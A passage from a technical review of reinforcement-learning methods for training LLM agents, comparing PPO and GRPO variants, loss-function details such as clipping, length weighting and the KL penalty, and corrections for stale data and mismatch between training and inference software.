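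These results matter for interpreting the SAO experiment. Hou and colleagues used 128 rollouts per update and JD's team used 128 or 256, and a value model should do well at these sizes. Zhu and colleagues' results on FrozenLake and BFCL, described earlier, also favoured PPO over GRPO. None of these comparisons shows whether a value model would still do better with much larger updates.

Wei and colleagues estimate that PPO with 128 rollouts per update took 91 GPU-hours to reach about the same score that GRPO with 512 rollouts reached in 342. Pretraining the value model added about 50 GPU-hours, but PPO's total was still less than half of GRPO's. At 2,048 rollouts, GRPO matched PPO with 18% to 29% less compute.

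The comparison still favours PPO in some ways. Wei and colleagues tried two learning rates and two numbers of training passes for the value model, but describe no similar search for GRPO. They discarded any group whose rollouts all had the same outcome and didn't replace it, which probably hurt GRPO most in small updates. They also gave the value model the hidden tests and the target state of each task. In mathematics, similar extra information changed validation scores by less than a point, but they didn't test its effect on the terminal agents. Each terminal score comes from a single training run.

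### A default now in question

Four of the five laboratory pipelines compared earlier use group comparison, so it is still the default. I wouldn't call the choice settled for agents. The best controlled experiment found that a value model was better when rollouts were scarce and unnecessary when they were plentiful, and it is hardest to generate many rollouts on long agent tasks. Zhipu's switch also deserves some weight, because it replaced a method that had already produced a working model. But Hou and colleagues' experiments can't show how much GLM-5.2 itself gained from the change.

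A team could settle this by training the same model, with at least 30 billion parameters, using each method on software tasks that often run past 100 turns. Both methods would use the same asynchronous system, clipping rule and tuning effort, with updates of 128, 512, 2,048 and 8,192 rollouts. Each setting would need at least three training runs, and the cost would include GPU time, container time and value-model pretraining. The value model would be the better choice if it reached the same score at a lower cost, at the update sizes laboratories can afford on such tasks. If GRPO again matched it by 2,048 rollouts, a laboratory that already runs updates of that size would have little reason to train a second network.

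## Which details of the loss function matter

The original GRPO formula divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards and by the length of each rollout. It also clips the probability ratio at equal distances above and below 1 and includes a KL penalty. Researchers have proposed changes to all four. On mathematics problems, some of the changes raised scores by several points, but most made little difference once the others were in place.

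The best-known set of changes is *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University. With GRPO, the Qwen2.5-32B base model had reached only 30% on AIME 2024, while DeepSeek had reported 47% for RL on the same model. *DAPO* then added five changes, each on top of the last.

| Training | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30% |
| + ignore rollouts that hit the length limit | 36% |
| + higher upper clipping limit | 38% |
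| + gradual penalty for very long rollouts | 41% |
| + equal weight for every token | 42% |
| + replace groups with identical rewards | 50% |

These steps don't measure the effect of each change alone. The last change added eight points, but it might have added more or less if it had come first.

### Two studies that changed one choice at a time

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly to train an 8-billion-parameter model on single-response mathematics. They fitted a curve to each run:

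$$R_C=R_0+\frac{R_{\max}-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R_C$ is the success rate on 1,000 held-out problems after $C$ GPU-hours, and $R_0$ is the starting rate. $R_{\max}$ is the ceiling that the run approaches, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute needed for half the gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. The fit measures how quickly a recipe learns separately from how high its success rate can go. In the longest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the next 50,000. Three repeats of one recipe gave ceilings that varied by up to ±0.015, so Khatri and colleagues treat differences within 0.02 as noise.

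Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran smaller experiments in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* but started from more models. They trained both the base and released versions of Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The released versions had already had further training. Each run used 5,000 easy, medium or hard mathematics problems. They show results as learning curves and report no repeated runs, so small differences between the curves mean little.

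### Dividing by the standard deviation

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, proposed Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right". It removes two divisions from the formula. The first changes the advantage from

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}\qquad\text{to}\qquad A_i=r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r)$$

One objection to dividing advantages by the standard deviation is that it gives extra weight to tasks the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails. Suppose seven of eight rollouts succeed. The one failure gets an advantage of −0.875 without division and −2.65 with it. If only four succeed, each failure gets −0.5 without division and −1 with it. Division therefore increases the weight of a lone failure from 1.75 to 2.65 times that of a failure in an evenly split group.

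The effect on the whole group is milder. The absolute values of the lopsided group's eight advantages add up to 44% of the even group's total without division and 66% with it. So even with division, lopsided groups don't dominate when every reward is 0 or 1. The extra weight might also help on hard tasks, where the model has only one success to learn from.

Graded rewards make the problem much worse. Suppose all eight rollouts pass the tests, but a bonus for brevity gives four of them a reward of 1.00 and the others 0.99. The standard deviation is 0.005, so dividing by it gives advantages of +1 and −1, the same as if half the rollouts had failed. Cursor left out the division for this reason, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*.

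The choice matters less with simple rewards. Khatri and colleagues found that dividing by the group's standard deviation, dividing by the whole batch's, and not dividing at all performed similarly. Liu, Liu and colleagues found that removing division by the batch's standard deviation made training more stable on easy problems, where almost every rollout soon earned the same reward, but had little effect on hard ones.

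Both studies ended up subtracting the group's mean and dividing by the batch's standard deviation. The division rescales every group by the same amount, so it keeps the size of updates steady without favouring some tasks over others.

Whether to divide by the group's standard deviation when normalizing rewards is unsettled. Zhipu's *GLM-5* does so in its reasoning stage but only subtracts the group's mean in its agent stage.

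### Dividing by length

The second division that Dr. GRPO removes is by the length of each rollout. If $\ell_{i,t}$ is the clipped term for token $t$ of rollout $i$, and $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens the model wrote in that rollout, the three versions are

$$\underbrace{\frac1G\sum_i\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_t \ell_{i,t}}_{\text{GRPO}}\qquad\underbrace{\frac{1}{\sum_i|y_i|}\sum_i\sum_t \ell_{i,t}}_{\text{DAPO}}\qquad\underbrace{\frac1G\sum_i\sum_t \ell_{i,t}}_{\text{Dr. GRPO}}$$

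GRPO divides each rollout's loss by its length, so if two failed rollouts have the same advantage, each token in a 10,000-token rollout gets a tenth of the penalty that each token gets in a 1,000-token one. This favours long failures over short ones and short successes over long ones. Liu, Chen and colleagues argue that this bias explains part of the growth in response length during RL, which other researchers had taken as a sign of deeper reasoning. They also found that popular open-source PPO implementations divided by length before GRPO existed, although PPO's own formula does not.

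*RL in Name Only?* (2025) supports the account with a different training method. Models trained on both correct and incorrect responses wrote longer outputs than models trained only on correct ones. Dr. GRPO also stopped wrong answers from growing steadily longer without reducing reasoning performance, but it removed both divisions at once.

The effect on accuracy is less consistent, and the best weighting seems to depend on the starting model. *DAPO* gained one point by giving every token equal weight, although its developers valued the change more for keeping training stable. Liu, Liu and colleagues found that it helped base models, while the released 8-billion-parameter model usually did better with GRPO's equal weight for every rollout. Khatri and colleagues got the highest ceiling with DAPO's version.

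### A higher upper clipping limit

DAPO raises the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.8. This is meant to prevent entropy collapse, in which the model's output distribution becomes so concentrated that the rollouts in a group are nearly identical, leaving no differences to compare.

Raising the limit has a small effect in one round of sampling, but the effect compounds because the limits reset after each round. A token with a probability of 0.01 can reach 0.0128 in one round before it stops contributing a gradient, instead of 0.012. If it rose to the limit every round, it would reach 0.30 in 14 rounds, instead of 19 with the old limit.

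Khatri and colleagues found that the upper limit affects the performance ceiling as well as the speed of learning. As they raised the limit, the ceiling rose and then fell. In Liu, Liu and colleagues' experiments, the best setting depended on the model. A higher limit helped the released models but either had no effect on the base models or made them worse. Among the released models, the smaller did best at 1.32, the highest value tested, and the larger at 1.28.

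With the limit at 1.2, clipping most often affected words such as "therefore", "if" and "but", which can begin a new line of reasoning. At 1.28, it more often affected common words such as "is" and "the". This supports DAPO's explanation. However, the result for base models is hard to reconcile with DAPO's own gain, which came from a base model. DAPO's model was at least four times larger, so size may explain the difference.

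### Groups without signal and rollouts that run too long

DAPO keeps sampling until every group in the batch contains at least one success and one failure, and this step produced its largest gain. Khatri and colleagues dropped groups with all successes or all failures without replacing them and still got a higher ceiling. Dropping these groups can matter because, although they contribute no gradient, they still count in the average and make each update smaller as the model solves more of its tasks. Khatri and colleagues also raised the ceiling by permanently removing any problem that the model solved at least 90% of the time.

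Replacing groups with zero advantage uses a lot of compute when each rollout takes many turns. The 11,576 attempts in Light and colleagues' GRPO run include those the training code rejected for this reason.

Rollouts that hit the length limit count as failures by default, even if the reasoning was sound and nearly finished. DAPO first excluded them from the loss, which added six points to the GRPO baseline's score. It then added a penalty that grows linearly from 0 at 16,384 tokens to −1 at 20,480.

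Liu, Liu and colleagues found that excluding responses that hit the length limit helped when the limit was 8,000 tokens but did much less at 20,000. Many of the responses cut off at the longer limit were repeating themselves and would never have finished, so excluding them protected fewer responses with sound reasoning. Cursor saw no benefit from the exclusion, and Composer 2's summaries keep most rollouts under the limit anyway.

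Khatri and colleagues kept most responses from being cut off at the length limit by inserting a sentence that told the model to stop thinking and answer. Using a length penalty instead did not improve their final recipe. In their experiments, training usually became unstable when 10% to 15% of responses hit the limit. Monitoring that percentage may therefore be more useful than choosing a masking rule.

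### The KL penalty

The case for dropping the KL penalty is that its original purpose doesn't apply when a program checks the answers. Liu, Chen and colleagues explain that trainers used the penalty with learned reward models, which are accurate only on text similar to their training data, to keep the policy close to that text. A program that checks answers stays accurate however far the policy moves. Removing the penalty also saves the memory and compute needed to run the reference model. The DAPO paper adds that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from where it started.

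These arguments are reasonable but are not experimental results. Zhipu removed the penalty from GLM-5's reasoning stage to speed up improvement, while Cursor kept one for Composer 2, and neither lab gives figures to support its choice. The argument for removal is also weaker for production agents, because part of their reward often comes from a model judge, which may become less reliable as the policy changes.

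Cursor changed how it estimates the penalty. The formula from *DeepSeekMath* becomes very noisy when the current policy is far from the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the policy gives it 0.001. If the policy writes that token, the formula returns 500 − log 500 − 1, or about 493. Cursor uses the plain log-ratio, which has the same average but returns only −6.2 for this token.

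### Ratios for tokens, ratios for rollouts

The remaining proposals change what the importance ratio measures or what happens when it becomes too large. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) introduced GSPO, which the Qwen team used for its Qwen3 models. It computes one ratio for the whole rollout, the geometric mean of the token ratios:

$$s_i=\Big(\prod_{t}\rho_{i,t}\Big)^{1/|y_i|}$$

Clipping then keeps or discards the whole rollout. If one token's probability triples in a 1,000-token rollout and the rest stay the same, $s_i$ is only 1.0011, so the clipping limits have to be very close to 1. The original limits were within a few ten-thousandths of 1 and would discard this rollout if it had succeeded. Khatri and colleagues had to widen them about tenfold.

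GSPO's developers report better stability than GRPO, especially for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) suggests that the benefit comes from discarding whole rollouts, because removing the ratio as a weight on the gradient barely changed the learning curves. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) and *HISPO* (2026) both raise the main objection, that a single ratio can't capture differences between parts of a response. This could be a problem for agents, since GSPO may discard a hundred-turn rollout when only some of its turns have drifted.

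CISPO, from the company MiniMax, keeps token ratios but never discards a token. It maximises

$$\mathrm{sg}\big(\min(\rho_{i,t},\epsilon_{\max})\big)\,A_i\,\log\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid y_{i,<t})$$

where $\mathrm{sg}$ means that the training code treats the capped ratio as a fixed number. With $\epsilon_{\max}=5$, a token whose ratio reaches 100 still contributes to the update, with a weight of 5.

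Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the ratio is the wrong thing to limit. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio is 100 and PPO stops the update, although less than 1% of the probability has moved. If a common token falls from 0.99 to 0.80, the ratio is 0.81, which is still inside the usual limits, although 19% has moved. Their method, DPPO, limits the change in probability instead. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* writes the simplest version as PPO with the limits

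$$1\pm\frac{\epsilon}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid y_{<t})}$$

With $\epsilon=0.1$, a token's probability can rise elevenfold, from 0.01 to 0.11, before clipping applies, while a token that starts at 0.90 can fall only to 0.80.

Qi, Zhou and colleagues also traced the source of collapse in a small mathematics experiment. Starting from a method with no clipping, they blocked only the updates that had lowered a token's probability by more than 0.5 in a failed rollout. Blocking these updates, which made up at most 0.5% of the total, was enough to keep training stable. When they raised the threshold to 0.8, training collapsed again.

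In Khatri and colleagues' comparison, GSPO and CISPO reached much higher ceilings than DAPO's loss. CISPO was slightly better than GSPO late in training and worked equally well with caps of 4, 5 and 8. Several GSPO runs diverged, and with a larger model, restarting from an earlier checkpoint did not help. But CISPO collapsed in some of Qi, Zhou and colleagues' experiments, including one with a 30-billion-parameter model, while DPPO remained stable. The results may differ because Khatri and colleagues' final recipe computed the model's last layer at higher precision, which reduces the differences between the generation and training software. In Qi, Zhou and colleagues' small experiment, those differences grew before CISPO collapsed.

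### Why the gains don't add up

The higher precision was one of the largest improvements that Khatri and colleagues found, raising the ceiling of an early recipe from 0.52 to 0.61. They then combined all their best choices and reversed them one at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Every version had a ceiling within their 0.02 margin of error, including the one without higher precision and the one with DAPO's loss. Several of the changes probably fix the same instability, so any one of them can improve an unstable recipe yet make little difference once the recipe is stable.

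Reversing a choice mostly affected the speed of learning. For example, $B$, which measures that speed, was 2.01 with CISPO and 1.77 with DAPO's loss. The changes that still affected the performance ceiling were outside the loss function.

| Change to the final recipe | Ceiling | GPU-hours to half the gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.610 | 2,542 |
| Batch size raised from 768 to 2,048 | 0.645 | 10,909 |
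| Longer responses, up to about 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 11,272 |
| Larger model (Llama-4 Scout) | 0.710 | 4,242 |
| Groups of 32 instead of 16, same total batch | 0.595 | 2,936 |

Training runs with larger batches or longer responses needed more than four times as much compute to reach half their gain, so both changes would have looked like mistakes in a short experiment.

Liu, Liu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about complicated recipes. Their Lite PPO uses PPO's ordinary clipping and no value model, with two additions: advantages computed from the group's mean and the batch's standard deviation, and equal weight for every token. It beat both GRPO and the full DAPO recipe on the 4- and 8-billion-parameter base models. On the smaller model, GRPO and DAPO peaked and then collapsed. The comparison favored Lite PPO, because its two additions were the ones that had worked best on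 these base models, while DAPO includes the higher clipping limit, which had not helped them. The comparison also excluded the released models, on which equal token weight had done worse.

### Whether the results carry over to agents

Khatri and colleagues leave multi-turn training to future work, and Liu, Liu and colleagues tested only mathematics. The best evidence from agents concerns clipping. In the previous section's experiments, a stricter clipping rule greatly improved Hou and colleagues' tool-using mathematics model, and using one ratio per rollout slightly helped the JD.com team's software agents. *ACLArena* uses GSPO throughout its agent training to guard against token ratios becoming unstable over long rollouts.

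The table lists the details with the most consistent evidence first. "Not compared" means that none of the studies discussed here isolated that detail's effect on agents.

| Detail | Evidence from mathematics | Evidence from agents |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing PPO's clipping rule | Usually faster or more stable; the best replacement is disputed | Large gain with Python, small gains on software |
| Dropping groups without signal | Helped in both experiments that tested it | Not compared |
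| Dividing by the standard deviation | Little effect, except on easy problems | Not compared; Zhipu and Cursor leave it out |
| Dividing by length | Depends on the starting model | Not compared; Cursor leaves it out |
| Higher upper clipping limit | Depends on the model | Not compared |
| Excluding overlong rollouts | Helps mainly when the limit is short | No benefit in Cursor's small experiments |
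| KL penalty | Mostly argument | Not compared; laboratories differ |

Length weighting is the detail most worth testing on agents, because their rollouts vary so much in length. If one failed attempt at the leap-year bug takes 10 turns and another takes 100 turns of similar size, GRPO weights them equally, while DAPO's formula gives the longer one ten times the weight. That extra weight on long failures might teach the agent to stop wandering, or to give up early on hard bugs. We can't learn which from experiments on math problems that the model answers in a single response.

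## How to train on stale data and across mismatched software

GLM-5, Composer 2 and many other recent agents learn partly from rollouts that an older version of the model generated. The software that generates those rollouts also computes slightly different probabilities than the training software does. Either problem can make training collapse, and together they may explain some of the conflicting results about algorithms in the last two sections.

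### Why training became asynchronous

In synchronous training, the trainer waits for a whole batch of rollouts before it updates the model. In the earlier example, one rollout in ten takes an hour and the others take ten minutes, so a batch of 128 will almost certainly include an hour-long rollout. The batch then takes about an hour while the average rollout takes 15 minutes, which leaves the processors that generate rollouts idle about three quarters of the time. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) notes that the spread can be even wider for coding agents, with some episodes lasting minutes and others hours or even days.

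Asynchronous training runs generation and training on separate processors at the same time. In *GLM-5*'s agent stage, the generation side produces rollouts continuously. The trainer takes a batch whenever enough have finished and sends new weights back after a fixed number of updates. *COPC* (2026), which proposes a correction for stale data, reports a 1.7-fold speedup over synchronous PPO. Reflection's run may be the largest published asynchronous one. It generated over 100 million rollouts in four weeks on about 10,500 GPUs, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*.

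Asynchrony also affects which rollouts the trainer receives first. Short ones finish early, so a trainer that takes rollouts in order of arrival starts with a skewed sample and may learn a false link between length and reward. The Solar Open 2 team therefore considers length and age when assembling a batch.

### Two errors in one ratio

In asynchronous training, the importance ratio contains two separate errors:

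$$\frac{\pi_\theta^{\text{train}}(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}^{\text{gen}}(y_t)}=\underbrace{\frac{\pi_\theta^{\text{train}}(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}^{\text{train}}(y_t)}}_{\text{staleness}}\times\underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}^{\text{train}}(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}^{\text{gen}}(y_t)}}_{\text{mismatch, }k_t}$$

The subscripts give the weights (current or old) and the superscripts give the software (training or generation). Each probability also depends on the preceding text, which the formula leaves out.

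Rollouts become stale when the model's weights change before training uses them. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) distinguishes updates that happen while the model is still writing a rollout from those that happen while the finished rollout waits in a queue. A shorter queue reduces only the second kind.

Training-inference mismatch occurs even when the weights are identical, because the training and inference programs add the same numbers in different orders and rounding makes the order matter. Marek and Ryabinin give an example in a 4-bit number format, where (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 is 3 but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) is 2. A single program can also change its order of operations when the batch size changes.

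Most of the differences are tiny. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) ran one sentence through both programs with the same Qwen3-8B weights. The two programs gave most tokens similar probabilities, but after "The problem states" the generation software wrote "that", while the training software gave the highest probability to a colon and a line break. In training runs with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the largest gap in log-probability was close to 1, so one program gave a token about 2.7 times the probability the other did.

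Mixture-of-experts models have larger gaps because a router sends each token to a few of the model's expert subnetworks, and a small rounding difference can change which ones.

### How small errors grow

If every token in a 10,000-token rollout has a ratio of 1.001, the ratio for the whole rollout is $1.001^{10{,}000}$, or about 22,000. With 0.999 per token, it is about 0.00005. Independent errors of 0.1% that are equally likely to go up or down mostly cancel, and would usually leave the rollout's ratio within about 10% of 1. The danger comes from consistent errors and rare large ones.

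Because the full product is unstable, most methods correct each token separately or drop whole rollouts. Correcting a token separately ignores how likely the current model is to write the text before it, so these methods are somewhat biased.

Errors can also grow from one update to the next. Suppose a model chooses between tokens A and B, and both always earn a reward of 1. The training software gives A a probability of 0.50, but the generation software gives it 0.51. A therefore appears slightly more often than the training software's probability implies, and the average update raises A's probability in proportion to that 0.01 difference. The generation software then loads the new weights and again gives A a slightly higher probability than the training software does. After enough rounds, the model can end up choosing A almost every time, even though A never earned a higher reward than B.

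Marek and Ryabinin call this effect drift. It explains why supervised training on another model's output is stable despite a far larger mismatch. The teacher in supervised training stays fixed, but in reinforcement learning it changes along with the student. Subtracting the group's mean reward weakens drift but doesn't remove it, because the expected reward still varies from point to point within a rollout.

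Mismatch can cause collapse without any staleness. The zero-mismatch study introduced VeXact, a generation program whose probabilities are identical to the trainer's, and trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on mathematics with one update per batch. It compared two runs that differed only in the generation program. The AIME 2024 score fell from 0.293 to 0.067 after step 280 with vLLM, the standard program, but kept rising with VeXact and reached 0.534.

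### Reweighting or dropping tokens

The exact correction multiplies each token's update by $k_t$, but a few huge ratios can then dominate a batch. Truncated importance sampling caps the weight at a constant $C$, often 2:

$$w_t=\min(k_t,\,C)$$

IcePop instead discards tokens on which the programs disagree too much:

$$w_t=\begin{cases}k_t & \text{if } 1/\beta\le k_t\le\beta\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

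GLM-5's reasoning stage uses $\beta=2$, so a token is dropped if either program gives it more than twice the probability the other does. Zhipu runs that stage entirely on-policy, so the main error to correct is the mismatch between the two programs.

The agent stage needs a different rule. The generation software may receive new weights several times during one rollout, and working out $\pi_{\text{old}}^{\text{train}}$ would mean keeping every old version of the model. Zhipu instead records each token's probability as the model writes it, then corrects both errors through the single combined ratio $r_t=\pi_\theta^{\text{train}}/\pi^{\text{gen}}$. Direct double-sided clipping gives a token the weight

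$$w_t=\begin{cases}r_t & \text{if } 1-\epsilon_\ell<r_t<1+\epsilon_h\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Hou and colleagues used this stricter clipping rule with wide limits, from 0.7 to 6 for mathematics with Python and from 0.2 to 4 for software. It is stricter than PPO's clipping because it ignores the sign of the advantage. If a token in a failed rollout has a ratio of 8, PPO keeps it at eight times its normal weight, while this rule drops it. That difference may be why standard GRPO collapsed in their experiments and GRPO with this rule did not.

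The table shows the weight each rule gives to three tokens with different mismatch ratios and no staleness.

| Rule | Ratio 0.4 | Ratio 1.3 | Ratio 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Exact ratio | 0.4 | 1.3 | 8 |
| Truncated importance sampling, $C=2$ | 0.4 | 1.3 | 2 |
| IcePop, $\beta=2$ | 0 | 1.3 | 0 |
| Double-sided clipping, 0.7 to 6 | 0 | 1.3 | 0 |

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, object that fixed limits fall mainly on tokens the model is unsure about. If $p$ is the trainer's probability for a token and $\varepsilon$ is the difference between the two programs' log-odds, then

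$$k_t=p+(1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon}$$

With $e^\varepsilon=2$, the ratio is 1.01 for a token with $p=0.99$ and 1.9 for one with $p=0.1$, even though the programs differ by the same amount in both cases. Calibrated importance sampling caps the ratio at $1+\lambda(1-p)$. With $\lambda=2.3$, the cap is about 1.02 for the first token and 3.07 for the second.

Marek and Ryabinin's score centering removes drift. It takes each token's gradient and subtracts the average gradient that the generation software's probabilities would produce at that point. In the example with A and B, the average push on A becomes exactly zero. The method needs only the 128 most probable tokens at each position and added less than 1% to training time.

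### Making the two programs agree

Other remedies reduce the mismatch itself. The simplest is to pass token IDs, rather than text, from the generation software to the trainer. A trainer that receives text must tokenize it again and may split it differently. For example, the model might have generated "leapyear" as "leap" and "year", while the trainer splits it into "le" and "apyear". The trainer would then score tokens the model never chose and could assign rewards to the wrong actions. Zhipu calls exact tokens critical for asynchronous training and records them for every generation request, but gives no figures for the benefit.

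Routing replay records which experts the generation software used for each token and makes the trainer use the same ones. *Stale but Stable* (2026) writes the weight of expert $e$ as

$$g_e=\frac{I_e\exp(z_e)}{\sum_{e'}I_{e'}\exp(z_{e'})}$$

where $I_e$ is 1 if the generation software chose that expert and 0 otherwise, and $z_e$ is the trainer's own routing score. The router can still learn through $z_e$. Cursor adds a safeguard, described in the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, that replaces recorded experts the trainer's router considers implausible. It reduced the mismatch among the worst 1% of cases.

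The evidence for routing replay is mixed. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) calls it the most important change for stable RL among those specific to mixture-of-experts models. *Relax* (2026) tested it on Qwen3-30B-A3B in two training systems and found that it cut the mismatch by about 38%, but rewards rose along the same curve with and without it. Perhaps the mismatch was too mild to matter in runs of that length.

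GLM-5's sparse attention creates a similar problem, because for each token it selects 2,048 earlier tokens to attend to. Recording that many choices at every position is impractical, so Zhipu relies on the deterministic selection operation mentioned earlier. Without it, training collapsed within a few RL steps and the model's output distribution became much narrower. Zhipu gives no scores for this comparison, but such a rapid failure is hard to attribute to chance.

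Higher numerical precision also helps, as it did in Khatri and colleagues' early recipe. Switching both programs from BF16 to FP16, a 16-bit format with finer steps between numbers, greatly reduces the mismatch but doesn't eliminate it.

Cursor's experience suggests that agreement between the trainer and the generation software matters more than precision. Composer 2's trainer uses a 4-bit format in the forward pass to match fast generation, and more precise 8-bit numbers in the backward pass, because generation has no backward pass to match. Cursor's first 4-bit format used one scaling factor for a whole block of tokens, so the result for one token depended on the others, and training diverged. Using a fast approximation for division during the 4-bit conversion also made training diverge, after about a hundred steps.

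### Which correction works best

Yu and colleagues ran the widest direct comparison. They trained three mixture-of-experts models on GSM8K with the same recipe, changing only the correction. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics tests over three training runs.

| Correction | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 28.9% | 35.2% | 67.8% |
| None | 31.0% | 35.8% | 68.3% |
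| Exact ratio | 32.5% | 35.5% | 68.7% |
| Truncated importance sampling | 31.4% | 36.0% | 69.1% |
| IcePop | 34.2% | 36.7% | 69.0% |
| GSPO | 28.9% | 36.5% | 69.2% |
| FP16 | 31.0% | 36.1% | 68.5% |
| Calibrated importance sampling | 34.8% | 37.2% | 69.9% |

The new method came first on all three models, but by only 0.4 to 0.7 points, and standard deviations between runs were as high as 2.5 points. On Qwen1.5-MoE, it scored below IcePop at every other positive value of $\lambda$ that Yu and colleagues tried, so its lead there depends on the choice of $\lambda$. The older methods ranked differently on different models, with GSPO last on one and second on another.

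The choice of threshold mattered much more than the choice of rule. With truncated importance sampling on Qwen1.5-MoE, lowering the cap from 2 to 1.13 reduced the average score from 31.4% to 8.9%, far below the untrained model. A comparison that tunes one method's threshold but copies the others from earlier papers can therefore easily rank the wrong method first.

Marek and Ryabinin compared corrections under deliberately severe staleness and software mismatch. The clipping rules from PPO and DAPO kept training stable when the generation software received new weights only every 64 updates. With the same rules, training collapsed when the weights were up to date but the generation software used 8-bit integers. The rules were designed for changes in probability that come from learning, so a method that handles stale data may still fail on mismatched software.

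Their larger experiment used Qwen3-30B-A3B without routing replay. With an 8-bit floating-point generator, training was stable even without a correction. When they also cut the stored attention data to 4 bits, uncorrected training collapsed within 200 steps, and training with IcePop-style token masking collapsed later. Training with truncated importance sampling or score centering did not collapse, and reached training accuracies of 51% and 52%, respectively. Truncation therefore beat masking here, but IcePop beat truncation on two of the three models in Yu and colleagues' experiment.

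Combining methods may be safer. The zero-mismatch study tested several mismatch corrections for GRPO on a small model. The correction that came closest to the VeXact run combined truncated importance sampling with a rule that drops a whole rollout if its total mismatch is too large.

Laboratories widely accept that asynchronous training, particularly of mixture-of-experts models, needs some correction. GLM-5, Composer 2, Solar Open 2, ZAYA1-8B, *Motif 3* (2026) and the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) all use at least one such correction. Which one to use is unsettled. Nearly all the direct comparisons use mathematics problems that the model answers in one response, and the best method varies with the model and the kind of error.

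### How stale is too stale

Production systems tend to allow much less staleness than researchers test. Motif 3 trains on rollouts at most one update old, and Mellum2 allows two. The next table lists experiments with older data.

| Study | Staleness | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *GAC* (2026), Qwen3-8B | 16 updates | The new method nearly matched synchronous training; other corrections lost 4 to 5 points |
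| *GAC* | 32 updates | The new method remained stable; uncorrected GRPO collapsed |
| Marek and Ryabinin | New weights every 64 updates | Truncation or masking combined with score centering did best |
| *COPC*, search agents | 64 updates | The new method kept its gains |

These limits aren't directly comparable, because one large update can change a model more than many small ones. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied both the learning rate $\eta$ and the number of updates between weight deliveries, $S$. They trained Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters using GRPO without any correction for staleness. In the main experiments, every run with $S\eta$ up to $1.6\times10^{-6}$ remained stable, and every run with $S\eta$ of $3.2\times10^{-6}$ or more collapsed. Doubling $S$ therefore roughly halves the highest safe learning rate.

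Among runs that collapsed, the delay did not affect the timing. Collapse came after 32 updates at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and after 320 at $10^{-7}$. These times are approximate because the method could record collapses only at weight deliveries. A slightly lower learning rate may therefore only postpone the failure. With $S=32$ and a rate of $10^{-7}$, an experiment that stopped after 300 updates would have looked successful. At $8\times10^{-8}$, training remained stable for about 1,400 updates.

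*Beyond Precision* (2026) argues that mismatch is also largely an optimisation problem, because it grows as training becomes noisier. Its method treats a sudden increase in response length as an early warning and lowers the learning rate. This outperformed standard importance sampling in the paper's experiments. The argument is compatible with drift, since smaller updates weaken the feedback, but it doesn't show that a lower rate prevents collapse in much longer runs.

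Trainers can also keep rollouts fresh by updating the model's weights while it is still generating. Motif 3 briefly pauses generation, loads the new weights and continues. It keeps the stored attention data from earlier tokens to avoid recomputing a long context. The updated model therefore uses intermediate results computed with the old weights. Because a rollout produced this way comes from more than one version of the model, Motif 3 combines the one-update age limit with truncated importance sampling.

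### When a sound algorithm looks unstable

The zero-mismatch study's GRPO runs show how mismatched software can make an algorithm look unstable. A 1.7-billion-parameter model kept a training reward of about 0.93 with VeXact, but with vLLM the reward fell under both usual ways of getting the old probabilities for the importance ratio. When the trainer recomputed them, the reward fell to about 0.40, partly recovered, and then dropped almost to zero after about 1,665 steps. When the trainer used the probabilities that vLLM had recorded, the reward fell to about 0.4 and stayed there.

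The usual monitoring might not have corrected that impression. With recomputed probabilities, two standard estimates of how far the policy had moved stayed nearly flat for the first 700 steps, while the reward was already falling. These estimates use a ratio of two probabilities that both came from the training software, so they couldn't reveal a disagreement with vLLM. Recorded probabilities revealed the disagreement, but many updates still had the wrong effect. In a separate test covering the first ten training steps, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the direction opposite to the sign of their advantage, compared with none when using VeXact.

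Mismatched software can distort comparisons between algorithms. Suppose a team compares plain GRPO with a new method that happens to discard extreme ratios. GRPO collapses and the new method doesn't, so the team credits its new objective, but the two might score the same with matched software. Mismatch may also explain the conflicting results for CISPO in the previous section.

Short experiments can also miss the problem, because drift takes time to build up. Marek and Ryabinin mention one team that found 8-bit generation stable with only a token-level correction, and a team at Microsoft whose runs diverged even though it used 16-bit generation and tried to minimise the mismatch. Marek and Ryabinin suggest that both findings are correct and that mild mismatch takes longer to do damage.

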